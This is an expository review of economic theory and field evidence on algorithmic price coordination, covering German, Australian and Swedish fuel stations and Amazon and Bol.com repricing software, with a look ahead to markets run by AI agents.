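# Field evidence of algorithmic price coordination and what it predicts for agent-run commerce

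## What price coordination by software means

Pricing software is any program that sets or recommends a seller's price. Airlines and hotels have used it since at least the 1980s, mostly as long lists of instructions for particular circumstances (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021, *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*). Newer programs forecast demand from past sales, or try out prices and keep the ones that earn most. Fuel stations, online shops, landlords and operators of grid batteries now use such programs, often while competing with sellers who use them too. For about a decade, economists, lawyers and competition authorities have asked whether customers pay more as a result than they would under ordinary competition.

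The question now extends to agent-run commerce, in which AI agents set prices, search, negotiate or pay on behalf of people and firms. An agent here is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. A household might tell a buyer agent to find a washing machine for under 500 euros, and the agent would search the shops, compare terms, perhaps haggle, and pay. A seller agent would quote a price and decide how far to drop it. *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), an OECD background note for competition authorities, describes agents that work together with little human supervision as a nascent technology that could reshape competition in search and customer service. Such markets differ from a petrol station in at least two ways. The customer also uses software, and the two sides may agree on a price that rival sellers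 never see. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) left markets with artificial agents on both sides for future work.

### Three prices

The competitive price results when each seller maximises its own profit, taking its rivals' current prices as given. It can be well above cost, because a seller whose product differs from the others keeps some customers even when it charges more. The joint-profit price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever caused it.

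Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate a market with two sellers and no costs. Each seller's sales equal 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price. If the rival charges *r*, a seller earns the most by charging (2.5 + 0.4*r*)/2. Both sellers do this when each charges 2.5/1.6, or about 1.56, which is the competitive price. If both always charge the same price *p*, each sells 2.5 − 0.6*p*, and their combined profit is highest when *p* is 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08.

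Each seller earns 2.44 per period at the competitive price and 2.60 at the joint-profit price, so both would prefer the higher price, but neither can hold it alone. If one stays at the joint-profit price of 2.08 while the other drops to 1.67, the one that drops earns 2.78 and the other earns 2.26.

### Coordination, collusion and agreement

Coordination means pricing that takes account of rivals' profits, whether or not anyone agreed to it. Economists often express it as a conduct parameter, the weight a seller appears to put on a rival's profit, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). In the market above, a weight of 0 gives a price of 1.56, a weight of 0.5 gives 1.79, and a weight of 1 gives 2.08.

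Collusion is a narrower term for coordination that sellers sustain by rewarding high prices and punishing undercutting. In Harrington's simplest version, every seller starts at a high price and keeps it as long as all the others do. If anyone undercuts, everyone returns to the competitive price. Harrington insists that collusion is this link between today's price and rivals' later conduct, and that a high price is only its result. Sellers who lobby a government into imposing a price floor also get prices above the competitive level, but we would not say they had colluded on price. Collusion is tacit when the sellers do not communicate.

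The legal term is "agreement", and it does not exactly match the economic terms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US competition statute of 1890, applies to agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts have looked for a "meeting of minds" and European courts for a "concurrence of wills". Courts also consider how sellers reached their understanding, so it may not be enough that each keeps its price up only because it expects the others to do the same, even though that seems to be a meeting of minds. According to Harrington, plaintiffs who win have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 2010 that Section 1 does not oblige sellers to compete; "it just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete." Tacit collusion can therefore be lawful even when it costs customers as much as a cartel does.

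### Why reaction speed matters

Collusion lasts only if punishment costs a seller more than undercutting earns it, which depends on how soon the punishment comes. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard model. Suppose *n* sellers offer an identical product at identical cost, and at the high price they share a daily profit of π. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes all of π each day until they react, *L* days later. They then cut their prices to cost permanently, and no seller makes a profit again. Let *d* be the daily discount factor, the value today of one euro of profit tomorrow.

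A seller that keeps to the high price earns π/*n* every day, which is worth (π/*n*)/(1 − *d*) in total. A seller that undercuts earns π for *L* days, worth π(1 − *d*^*L*)/(1 − *d*). Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

*d*^*L* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The formula combines the cases of many sellers and slow price changes, which Ivaldi and colleagues treat separately. With *d* = 0.95, it gives the following.

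| Sellers | Bar (1 − 1/*n*) | Reaction lag | *d*^*L* | Can the high price hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 14 days | 0.488 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 day | 0.95 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3 days | 0.857 | No |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 day | 0.95 | Yes |

Two shopkeepers who check each other's prices once a fortnight react slightly too slowly to sustain a coordinated price. With software that reacts within a day, they could sustain one easily, and so could ten shopkeepers.

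A daily discount factor of 0.95, however, implies far more impatience than any ordinary interest rate. It makes sense if sellers see a roughly one-in-twenty chance each day that an outside event, such as a new product that drives them both out, will end the arrangement anyway. At an interest rate of 10% a year and no such risk, two sellers could tolerate a lag of about seven years, and ten sellers a lag of about thirteen months. Taken literally, the model then implies that almost any stable market could sustain monopoly prices without software. The model gives the conditions under which high prices could last, but Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting whether a given industry will reach them. Strictly, it also doesn't matter how far sellers' discount factor exceeds the minimum required, although Bruttel, in *The critical discount factor as a measure for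 cartel stability?*, reports laboratory evidence for the intuition that a higher minimum makes tacit collusion more fragile.

The example also assumes that every seller sees every price. If sellers see only their own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes for a day, a seller that sells nothing can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or there were no buyers. It has to start a price war in either case, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. Some price wars therefore start when nobody has cheated, which makes collusion less profitable. In Ivaldi and colleagues' version of this model, collusion becomes impossible once demand vanishes more than half the time. Fast software helps little here unless it can also see rivals' prices.

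Differences between products can make collusion easier or harder. When buyers have favourite brands, undercutting wins fewer customers and is less tempting, but a price war also hurts less, so it is a weaker deterrent. Unequal costs make collusion harder because a low-cost seller has less to fear from a price war. Adding sellers raises the threshold for sustaining collusion and also makes it harder for them to settle on the same price without talking. Theory going back to the 1960s and later laboratory experiments agree that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes in its review.

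### Four routes to higher prices

In the simplest form of price coordination by software, managers agree on a price and use programs to detect cheating and respond to it. Cartels are much older than the laws against them. Harrington mentions a pact between Pope Paul II and King Ferdinand of Naples over the sale of alum, four centuries before the Sherman Act. Automating a cartel does not change its legal character. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that competition authorities see no need for new law when firms explicitly agree to collude through an algorithm.

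A shared provider is an outside firm whose software sets prices for several competing sellers. If the software draws on data from all its clients, the provider can coordinate their prices without the sellers ever communicating with each other. Tenants allege this in their lawsuits against RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software. In a milder form, the provider doesn't pool data, but sellers respond alike to the same conditions because they run the same program. In both cases, the effect should depend on penetration, the share of a local market that uses the software, because a provider with only one client in a town has nobody to coordinate. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, grants that outsourcing pricing to a specialist can be efficient, so sellers may have a good reason to sign up. That motive is difficult to distinguish from a common plan.

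A repricer is software that changes a seller's posted price by a rule in response to rivals' prices. If it reacts fast, it can raise prices even when only one seller has it. Suppose one seller in the two-seller market installs a repricer that instantly matches its rival's price, and the rival knows this. The rival can no longer win customers from that seller by cutting its price. Because the two prices always move together, the rival's sales are now 2.5 minus 0.6 times its own price, so it maximizes its own profit by charging 2.08, which is the joint-profit price.

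Brown and MacKay (2025) generalise this point in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*. They assume that the slower seller maximises only its current profit, which rules out collusion in the usual models. A faster seller that commits to its pricing rule for some time can still push prices far above the competitive level, sometimes leaving consumers worse off than under collusion. The slower seller does not need to know about the rule. If it adjusts its price by trial and error, it finds low prices unrewarding because the faster seller quickly cuts its own price in response. Brown and MacKay call this coercion. It does not fit the usual categories well, because the faster seller punishes low prices as a colluding seller would, but only one seller follows the rule and neither cares about the other's profit. Their earlier paper, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), found that simple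 rules of this kind can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium.

Independent learning has drawn most of the academic attention. Each seller runs its own program, which experiments with prices and adapts to the results, and nobody instructs it to avoid undercutting rivals. In the best-known simulations, by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pairs of such programs arrived at high prices and appeared to punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same setting and also found high prices and apparent punishment. But the programs responded in much the same way when a rival *raised* its price. The apparent punishment was also a poor deterrent, because a seller that chose the best possible departure from the pattern would have gained 17.5% on average. On Harrington's definition, these prices are supracompetitive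 but not collusive.

Even cruder programs can push prices above the competitive level. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study sellers whose software estimates demand from its own past prices and sales and ignores rivals. When two sellers' prices happen to rise together, each loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone. The software therefore underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and sets the next price too high, which reinforces the error. If the sellers start by trying similar prices, all above or all below the competitive level, their prices end up above that level and can reach the monopoly level.

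Wu and Zeevi are less alarmed. In their model, prices return to the competitive level if sellers that ignore rivals' prices keep experimenting vigorously enough. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its estimates also earns more than one that ignores them, so a profit-seeking firm should start including them, and the high prices disappear once every firm does. These results are compatible with those of Baek and colleagues, whose sellers experiment only at the start. Which paper is closer to practice depends on how long firms keep using a flawed model that happens to be profitable, and neither paper's simulations can show how long that is.

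### What a price rise can show

Prices may also change for an innocent reason when sellers adopt software. Responsive pricing means adjusting faster or more accurately to demand and cost. It can lower prices, as when a grocer marks down bread before it goes stale, and Assad and colleagues count better stock management and less waste among its benefits. It can also raise prices without taking rivals' profits into account. If a manager has been charging too little out of habit, the software will raise the price, possibly no further than the competitive price.

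The two-seller market shows how hard the explanations are to separate. Suppose a researcher sees the price rise from 1.56 to 1.79 after both sellers adopt software. Coordination with a conduct parameter of one half would cause that increase. If each seller still pursued only its own profit, a rise in demand that lifts the 2.5 to 2.86 would also cause it, as would a new cost of 0.36 per unit. Sales figures can distinguish stronger demand from coordination, because sales rise with stronger demand and fall from 1.56 to 1.43 under coordination. But they fall by the same amount when the cause is cost. The researcher must know the cost to separate those two explanations, because the margin, price minus cost per unit, rises under coordination and falls when the cause is cost.

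Clark and Ershov name the same three obstacles to studying price coordination by software in real markets as Assad and colleagues. Adoption is usually unseen because firms seldom announce what software they use. Researchers often have to infer it from behaviour, such as a shop suddenly changing its prices ten times a day instead of five, and some of those inferences will be wrong. Adoption is also not random. Sellers with better managers may be quicker to buy software and would have raised their margins without it, so a plain comparison of adopters with other sellers would attribute the effect of better management to the software.

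The remaining obstacle is that rival explanations could account for the same price rise, even if the other two obstacles were fully solved. A researcher who assigned software to sellers at random could learn that it raised prices, but not whether the cause was coordination, responsive pricing or a better ability to charge different customers different prices. One option is a conduct test, which checks statistically whether observed prices fit better with sellers maximising their own profits or their joint profit. Its results are only as good as the estimates of demand and cost it relies on. Researchers can also compare sellers that face local competitors with sellers that have none. A petrol station with no competitors nearby has nobody to coordinate with, so if its margin rises as much as other stations' when the software arrives, coordination is probably not the cause.

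## Fuel stations that adopted pricing software

The best-known field study of pricing software makes this comparison between fuel stations with and without local rivals. Clark and Ershov published it with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. The study covers Germany, where trade publications suggest that AI pricing software for fuel stations became widely available in 2017.

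Germany suits such a study because the state collects fuel prices. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal competition authority, which passes the data to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The government introduced the rule because it worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel. The feed also gives a station's software its rivals' prices almost immediately. The study uses prices from about 14,500 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

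### Detecting software from prices

The researchers inferred which stations had bought software from changes in how each station priced. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, describe the method separately. The published study follows four markers at each station:

- how many times a day it changes its price
- how fast it responds when a rival changes price
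- how it responds to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how it responds to local weather.

Suppliers advertised abilities of this kind, promising software that reacts "rapidly, continuously and intelligently" to the market. For each marker, the researchers split each station's record at every possible week and measured how much the marker differed before and after. They took the week with the largest difference as the most likely break. A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four markers broke within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, which matches the suppliers' promotional material.

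That timing is better evidence than the four-week rule. Every record has some week at which the difference is largest, even if nothing happened. If a station's four break weeks fell at random over three years, the chance that at least two would land within four weeks of each other is about one in four. Also requiring the breaks to be large would lower that chance. Random breaks would not bunch in one summer, but another change that affected many stations at once could cause the same bunching.

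Better-run stations may adopt sooner, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. Their instrument was adoption by the station's brand. Brands had helped their stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, and a brand's decision should not depend on who manages a particular station. The researchers could not observe the brands' decisions either, so they used the share of each brand's stations that they had classified as adopters.

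### What happened to margins

Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but there was no comparable rise at stations without a local rival. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% relative to markets where none did. *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader* (Friberg 2024), a study for Sweden's competition authority, gives this last effect as 3.1 cents a litre, or 36%.

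On a pump price of around 1.40 euros, 3.1 cents is only about 2%, but it makes a large difference to the seller because fuel margins are thin. Rrukaj and Steen (2025) found a similar disproportion in *Asymmetric Cost Pass-Through in Gasoline Markets*, which did not study pricing software. Stations passed on cost changes unevenly, which added only about 3% to consumer prices but accounted for nearly 40% of the firms' gross margins.

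The German estimates changed as the researchers refined their method. In a 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors reported a rise of 9% on average and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted. A January 2021 draft used three markers and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The size of the effect may therefore depend on which stations count as adopters. In all versions, there was a large rise where both rivals adopted, but no detectable rise at isolated stations or where only one of two rivals adopted.

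Responsive pricing can't easily account for this pattern, because it should also help a station that has no rivals, or one whose rival still sets prices by hand. The pattern also fits poorly with Brown and MacKay's model of coercion, in which one fast seller is enough to raise prices.

Where every station adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow a rise. Clark and Ershov compare this behaviour to punishment of undercutting, or to price matching. Part of the result follows from how the researchers defined adoption, because response speed is one of the four markers and stations that became faster were therefore more likely to count as adopters. The definition does not explain why stations sped up only for cuts, so that difference is more informative than the faster responses themselves.

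In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. The researchers take the delay as a sign that the programs needed time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so the study covers only about half a year of higher margins in a typical market.

### Other explanations for the German result

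The finding that software does little for a seller without rivals is based on a small group of stations. According to Friberg, only 526 of the 14,565 stations had no rival under the study's definition, which uses driving time. If a fifth of them adopted the software, as in the country as a whole, the finding comes from about 100 adopters. There were also about 790 markets with exactly two stations. If stations had adopted independently, both would have adopted in only about 30 of these markets. The true number may well be higher, because stations of the same brand or region probably adopted together.

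The instrument could also fail if brands changed other things at the same time. Suppose that in 2017 a brand's headquarters decided to review prices several times a day and no longer start local price wars. Several markers would break together at its stations, and the researchers would count them as adopters. The brand's share of adopters, which is the instrument, would then rise along with its margins. Isolated stations would not reveal the mistake, because a decision to compete less has no effect at a station without competitors. Brands in this market do set such policies. Shell, for example, introduced price matching in 2015, though this was too early to explain a break in 2017.

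As a check, the 2021 draft replaced brand adoption with the availability and quality of local broadband, which most pricing software needs. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger. The similarity is reassuring because a brand's strategy shouldn't affect local broadband. But broadband may have improved fastest in places that were changing in other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for the local characteristics they measured.

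Mistakes in identifying adopters can also make the effect look too large. An instrumental-variables estimate divides the instrument's effect on margins by its effect on measured adoption, and that divisor is too small if the researchers missed many real adopters.

Even if software caused the rise, the price data can't show what kind it was. Clark and Ershov describe programs that learn from experience, as the suppliers do in their promotional material, but Friberg points out that German stations may mostly have used fixed rules. It is also unclear whether rivals used the same product. Harrington (2024) writes that stations across Germany widely adopted the software of one supplier, a2i Systems. If local rivals were all its clients, the shared supplier could have caused the higher margins. If they used different programs, those programs reached higher prices without a common source. Clark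 and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of fuel-pricing software, which would help distinguish these cases. The question also matters legally, as the lawsuit over Kalibrate, another supplier of such software, illustrates.

### How people coordinated prices in Perth

Stations can also change their pricing abruptly without new software. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) follows 687 stations in Perth, Western Australia, from 2001 to the start of 2015. A state scheme called Fuelwatch requires retailers to submit the next day's prices by 2 p.m. and keep them for 24 hours. Stations therefore need at least a day to respond to a rival's price, which is still easily fast enough to sustain a high price in the standard model of collusion. Prices moved in cycles. A typical station raised its price by about 11 Australian cents a litre in one jump and then cut it a little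 each day until the next jump.

BP, the largest retailer, gradually led the others to a more profitable version of this cycle. In April 2009 it began raising its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. That August, Caltex moved its increases to Fridays, and BP's other rivals did the same. BP kept to Wednesdays for another four months, which left its prices 10–15% above its rivals' for two days of every week. It then stopped leading the increases, and the cycle became unstable.

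In March 2010, after resuming its Wednesday price increases, BP skipped one and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week, its three largest rivals all raised prices on Thursday, while some BP stations went back to leading on Wednesday. About ten weeks later, BP skipped another Wednesday to see whether the others would raise prices without a leader. Caltex did, but the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. BP returned to leading and repeated the experiment five times over the next two years, with more success. From August 2012, BP no longer led, and the large retailers all raised prices on Thursdays.

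They had also settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day. With the cuts fixed, a larger jump on Thursday raised margins for the whole week. The average margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of the increase was a national trend, but Perth's margins also rose relative to those in other Australian cities, by 19% to 64% depending on the period and weeks included. The rise of almost 40% in small German markets is within that range.

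Byrne and de Roos attribute the change to BP's leadership and experiments, with no role for pricing software. They can't rule out phone calls or other explicit communication, but rivals joined slowly and unevenly, which suggests that BP was communicating through its prices. They also confirm the changes of 2009 and 2010 with structural break tests, which the German study uses to detect software. The German markers are more specific to software, since a human manager would have little reason to start responding to the weather in the same month as responding faster to rivals. Still, the Perth case makes it more plausible that German stations coordinated, though less certain that software was the reason.

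Coordination can take years even when firms get information quickly. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne 2026) describes fuel retailers who could signal to each other through prices in near real time on a digital platform. They went through three years of experiments and price wars before gradually settling on a way of signalling that gave them stable profit growth.

More information can strengthen competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies fuel retailers that had shared detailed, frequent data on each other's prices. After an antitrust settlement, one firm lost access to the data while the others kept it, and competition weakened. The paper's explanation is that a firm without detailed data on its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own price, which leads to higher margins.

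### Sweden, where researchers know who uses software

A Swedish government inquiry had required fuel companies to report their use of pricing software, so Friberg knew which stations used which kind of program and when, and did not need to infer adoption from prices. He studied petrol prices at the four largest chains from January 2021 to August 2023. Three of the chains used rule-based programs from outside suppliers, and two of these shared a supplier. The fourth set its prices by hand. Only eight stations, all in one chain, used AI, and three of them stopped using it within about ten months.

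Those eight stations changed their prices about 286 times a month with AI, compared with 33 times without it. The median price increase fell from 29 öre to 1 öre (0.01 krona). Margins at the AI stations were about 11 öre a litre lower than at other stations in the chain. Friberg also compared the four stations that adopted AI in December 2022 with stations in the same part of the country, and found margins about 14 öre lower, or a little over one euro cent. This is the opposite of the German result. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg 2025), an English-language paper on the same market, also describes margins as somewhat lower with AI.

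With only eight stations, chance local events could affect the results. AI stations also charged relatively more in the afternoon, when demand peaks. Friberg's margins do not account for how much fuel each station sold at each price, and including those volumes might narrow the gap.

The Swedish and German results can both be true. In Germany, margins did not rise in markets where only some stations adopted pricing software. All the Swedish AI stations belonged to one chain, so none of them faced a large competitor that also used AI. The rise in Germany also took about a year to begin, and six of the eight Swedish stations used AI for less than nine months in the period Friberg studied.

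The two studies also use different comparison groups. The German researchers compared adopters with stations whose pricing showed no sign of new software. Friberg compared AI stations with others in the same chain, which probably already used rule-based software. If rule-based software had raised margins throughout Sweden, the AI stations could charge less than the rest of their chain but still more than they would if no station used pricing software.

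Friberg could not test whether rule-based software had raised margins, because the chains already used it widely before his data began. He instead looked at how fast stations responded to each other in 19 local markets with exactly two stations.

| Pricing at the two stations | Price changes a month (average) | Minutes to follow a cut (median) | Minutes to follow a rise (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
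| Software from different suppliers | 11.6 | 40 | 37 |
| Software from the same supplier | 18.1 | 95 | 35 |
| Software at one, manual pricing at the other | 25.3 | 163 | 86 |

Where both stations in a market used pricing software, they followed price cuts faster and changed prices less often. Friberg treats this as a small warning sign because, in theory, fast responses to cuts could keep prices high. Perhaps surprisingly, prices were steadier and responses to cuts were faster when the stations' software came from different suppliers than when it came from the same one. With only 19 markets, though, a few unusual stations could explain any of these differences.

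Even the fastest pairs in Sweden typically took 40 minutes to follow a price cut, whereas the German study looked for responses within five minutes. Swedish stations usually depend on a person to check rivals' prices, while German software can read them from the official feed. Friberg thinks the gap between software and manual pricing could widen if Sweden created a similar feed.

Swedish retailers may also have less to gain from software that discourages undercutting if they seldom undercut each other anyway. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) found that four companies sell about three-quarters of the country's petrol and diesel and closely follow each other's prices. The market leader, Circle K, publishes recommended prices on its website, and other companies follow its changes. The authority also found that local price wars have become smaller and less frequent in recent years.

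Friberg reviewed the literature in 2024 and found very few field studies of pricing software in any industry. A stronger test of the German result would need records of which program each station used, as in Sweden, and enough local markets where every competitor had used pricing software for well over a year.

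## Automatic repricing in online shops

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion* uses records from a company that supplies repricing software to Amazon merchants. The records show, to within a few days, when a merchant handed an item's pricing over to the software. The German fuel researchers had no such records and had to infer the timing from the prices themselves.

### Competing for the Buy Box

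On Amazon, all sellers of the same product share one page, and the Dutch marketplace Bol.com has a similar arrangement. bol's *Why do I sometimes see the same product at different prices* (2026) gives the example of a wireless speaker that several sellers offer at different prices. The platform features one of these offers in the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase buttons. According to The Sling, a website on competition policy, around 80% of Amazon purchases go through the Buy Box.

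Amazon does not publish its rule for choosing the featured offer (the Buy Box). *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* lists the sellers' prices and past performance among the likely factors. Musolff estimates that a seller loses more than half of its demand through the Buy Box if a rival cuts its price by 1%.

Most sellers who want to keep up with competitors' prices buy a ready-made repricer. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, found 185 of them on sale from 130 firms, some for a few dozen euros a month. Many follow fixed rules. Prisync, for example, lets a seller price 5 euros above its cheapest competitor as long as that price is at least 5 euros above cost. Other suppliers claim that their products learn from the market, but Calzolari and Hanspach's evidence came only from websites and trial accounts. Bramante, in *Algorithms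 in the Wild*, ran a custom-built repricer on a marketplace to study the commercial ones, and found them often less sophisticated than expected. Even simple programs could behave collusively under some market conditions.

Simple pricing rules can also produce absurdly high prices. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of repricing therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

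In 2016, Chen, Mislove and Wilson published the first measurement of how common repricing was. Calzolari and Hanspach summarise the result as roughly 30% of prices on Amazon's US marketplace, and expect the share to have grown considerably since. Their survey can't confirm that growth because it counts the repricing products on sale, not the sellers who use them. Musolff's records can't either, because they come from a supplier of repricers.

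### What happened when sellers switched on a repricer

According to Musolff, sellers who started using a repricer cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%, though the timing of the two declines differed. The table gives these changes in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.

| Days after switching on | Seller's own price | Buy Box price | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
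|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | +0.1 | +5.7 percentage points |
| 5 | −9.2 | −1.4 | +9.9 |
| 15 | −12.7 | −4.6 | +11.3 |
| 30 | −14.7 | −6.2 | +9.5 |
| 60 | −16.7 | −9.5 | +9.1 |

On the first day, the sellers' own prices dropped but the Buy Box price did not change. This would be expected if many of them had been charging more than the featured offer and the software cut their prices to just below it. The sellers had previously held the Buy Box about 26% of the time, and their share rose immediately. The market price fell over the following two months, presumably as rivals responded.

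That later fall is harder to attribute to the software. Prices may drop anyway as a product ages, and a merchant may switch on a repricer because competition is getting tougher. Prices were flat in the two weeks before the switch, which is some evidence against both explanations, but Musolff could follow most items for much longer after the switch than before it. The estimates cover 27,314 offers, where an offer is one merchant's listing of one product. A merchant can turn on repricing for many offers at once, so the number of independent decisions is smaller.

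It is also unclear whether the repricer raised merchants' profits. Musolff had data on sales and costs as well as prices for 4,035 offers. Prices for these offers fell much less after the switch, and sales and profits went down. Musolff warns that these merchants are unusual, because sellers who report their costs to the repricing company are probably sophisticated.

### Raising the price to bring rivals up

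Undercutting works well against rivals with fixed prices but badly against rivals who also undercut, because the two repricers take turns lowering the price until they reach their minimum prices. Suppliers of repricing software have therefore added "resetting" rules, which raise the price again when it gets too low or at regular times.

To illustrate a cycle, suppose two merchants sell the same kettle, which costs each of them 20 euros. Each merchant's repricer undercuts the other's price by 1 euro. One, the undercutter, has a floor of 22 euros. The other, the resetter, has a floor of 26 euros and jumps to 34 euros when undercutting would take it below that floor.

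| Stage | Undercutter | Resetter |
|---|---|---|
| The resetter has just jumped, and the undercutter follows | 33 | 34 |
| The resetter undercuts | 33 | 32 |
| The undercutter replies | 31 | 32 |
| Six more cuts later | 25 | 26 |
| The resetter would have to charge 24, so it jumps | 25 | 34 |
| The undercutter follows | 33 | 34 |

The undercutter has no instruction to raise prices. It goes from 25 to 33 euros only because its rival now charges 34 and it prices 1 euro below. As prices fall again, the lower of the two averages 29 euros, whereas two undercutters would have ended up at their minimum prices.

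A seller that resets its price to a high level loses sales until its rival follows, so it helps to reset when few people are shopping. In a typical daily cycle in Musolff's data, the price rose sharply between 2 and 5 a.m. Chicago time and came down when the day began. One repricer, Informed, offers to reset prices during the hours with the fewest past sales "in order to help drive prices up". Another, SellerSnap, has a "Yo-Yo" rule that a seller could set to charge the maximum price for 20 minutes in every 180.

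Musolff tested whether rivals follow a seller's price increases. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. The effect was weaker and less clear in crowded markets, where many sellers don't reprice and so don't follow increases.

The Buy Box price rose slowly. It did not move at first, and was about 3% higher after 30 days, 5% after 60 and 8% after 90. A repricer that simply follows its rival should react within minutes, and there is some evidence of such a quick reaction. When the repricing company's system was overloaded, it skipped some scheduled resets, and rivals' prices were about 1.2% higher on days when the reset went through. Most of the 11.4% must therefore have another source, such as rivals changing their own rules or leaving the market. The quick reaction is better established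 than the rest of the effect, because a server overload has little to do with competition for any one product.

Musolff describes resetting as tacit collusion, but it fits Harrington's definition poorly, because the resetter raises its price once its rival has undercut it far enough. If anything, this rewards the rival for undercutting rather than punishing it.

### What happens if resetting spreads

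Musolff's model predicts that when an undercutter competes with a resetter, the average price over the cycle equals the monopoly price. Prices above the monopoly price near the top of the cycle offset those below it near the bottom. The kettle example would fit this prediction if a seller with no competitors would charge 29 euros.

The pairing matters, however. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost, and so do two resetters, because each gains by setting its whole cycle just below the other's. If a share *g* of merchants use undercutting rules, the rest use resetting rules, and they meet at random in pairs, the average price in the long run is

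cost + 2*g*(1 − *g*) × (monopoly price − cost).

The factor 2*g*(1 − *g*) reaches its maximum of one half when the two kinds of merchant are equally common. The average kettle price would then be 24.50 euros, halfway between cost and the monopoly price. This is a big increase if competition had kept the price near 20 euros, but it is far from every merchant charging the monopoly price.

The model also shows why falling prices today may be a poor guide to future prices. Undercutting rules spread first because they are cheap and work well while most rivals still have fixed prices. As more undercutters compete with each other, their profits disappear and some merchants switch to resetting. Under certain conditions on costs, the average price falls at first, then rises above its starting level. A study conducted during the dip would find that repricers benefit customers because it would miss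 the later increase.

Prices might not rise this way if a product has two or more undercutters. They keep reacting to each other and ignore a resetter's jump, so no cycle forms. Less price-sensitive customers would not necessarily prevent high prices, because the resetter then does better by staying near the monopoly price all the time, and an undercutter that cuts in small steps ends up just below it.

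Cycling was still rare at the time of the study, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricer. Exactly one offer on a product was cycling 1.49% of the time. When any offer was cycling, two were 35% of the time, far more often than random noise would produce. Musolff counted only runs of at least four cycles with at least seven steps each, and so missed many real runs. The count also leaves out merchants who match each other's prices, because two of them could hold a steady price at the monopoly level.

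### Algorithmic sellers on Bol.com

Wieting and Sapi (2021), in *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, studied around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com over more than two months. Their results depend heavily on how many sellers a product has:

- With a single seller, pricing software lowered the price.
- With a medium number of sellers, the Buy Box price was particularly high if two algorithmic sellers competed for it.
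- With many sellers, algorithmic sellers competed fiercely and lowered the Buy Box price.

Coordination can't explain the single-seller result. Wieting and Sapi attribute it to responsive pricing, since software can correct prices that are too high across thousands of products and a product manager can't do that by hand. If the software generally lowered prices, responsive pricing would not explain why prices were high where two algorithmic sellers sold the same product.

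But these comparisons are between different products. Merchants choose what to sell, and two of them may both use repricing software on a product because its margins are already good. Wieting and Sapi say only that the high prices are consistent with collusion. The prices would also be consistent with one seller resetting its price and the other undercutting it, which would fit Musolff's finding that resetting works best with few competitors. A later version of the research by Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting (2024) likewise found that the effect on margins varies with the number and kind of competitors, and that simple rules can produce the typical pricing patterns, as Calzolari and Hanspach report.

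Algorithmic sellers on Bol.com were also more likely to win the Buy Box, so where they raised prices, most customers saw the higher price first.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Large retailers mostly sell from their own websites, without a shared Buy Box. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from the five largest online sellers in the US (Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens). Their results cover April 2018 to October 2019, and they kept the retailers anonymous. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices only in the early morning, and two changed them only once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

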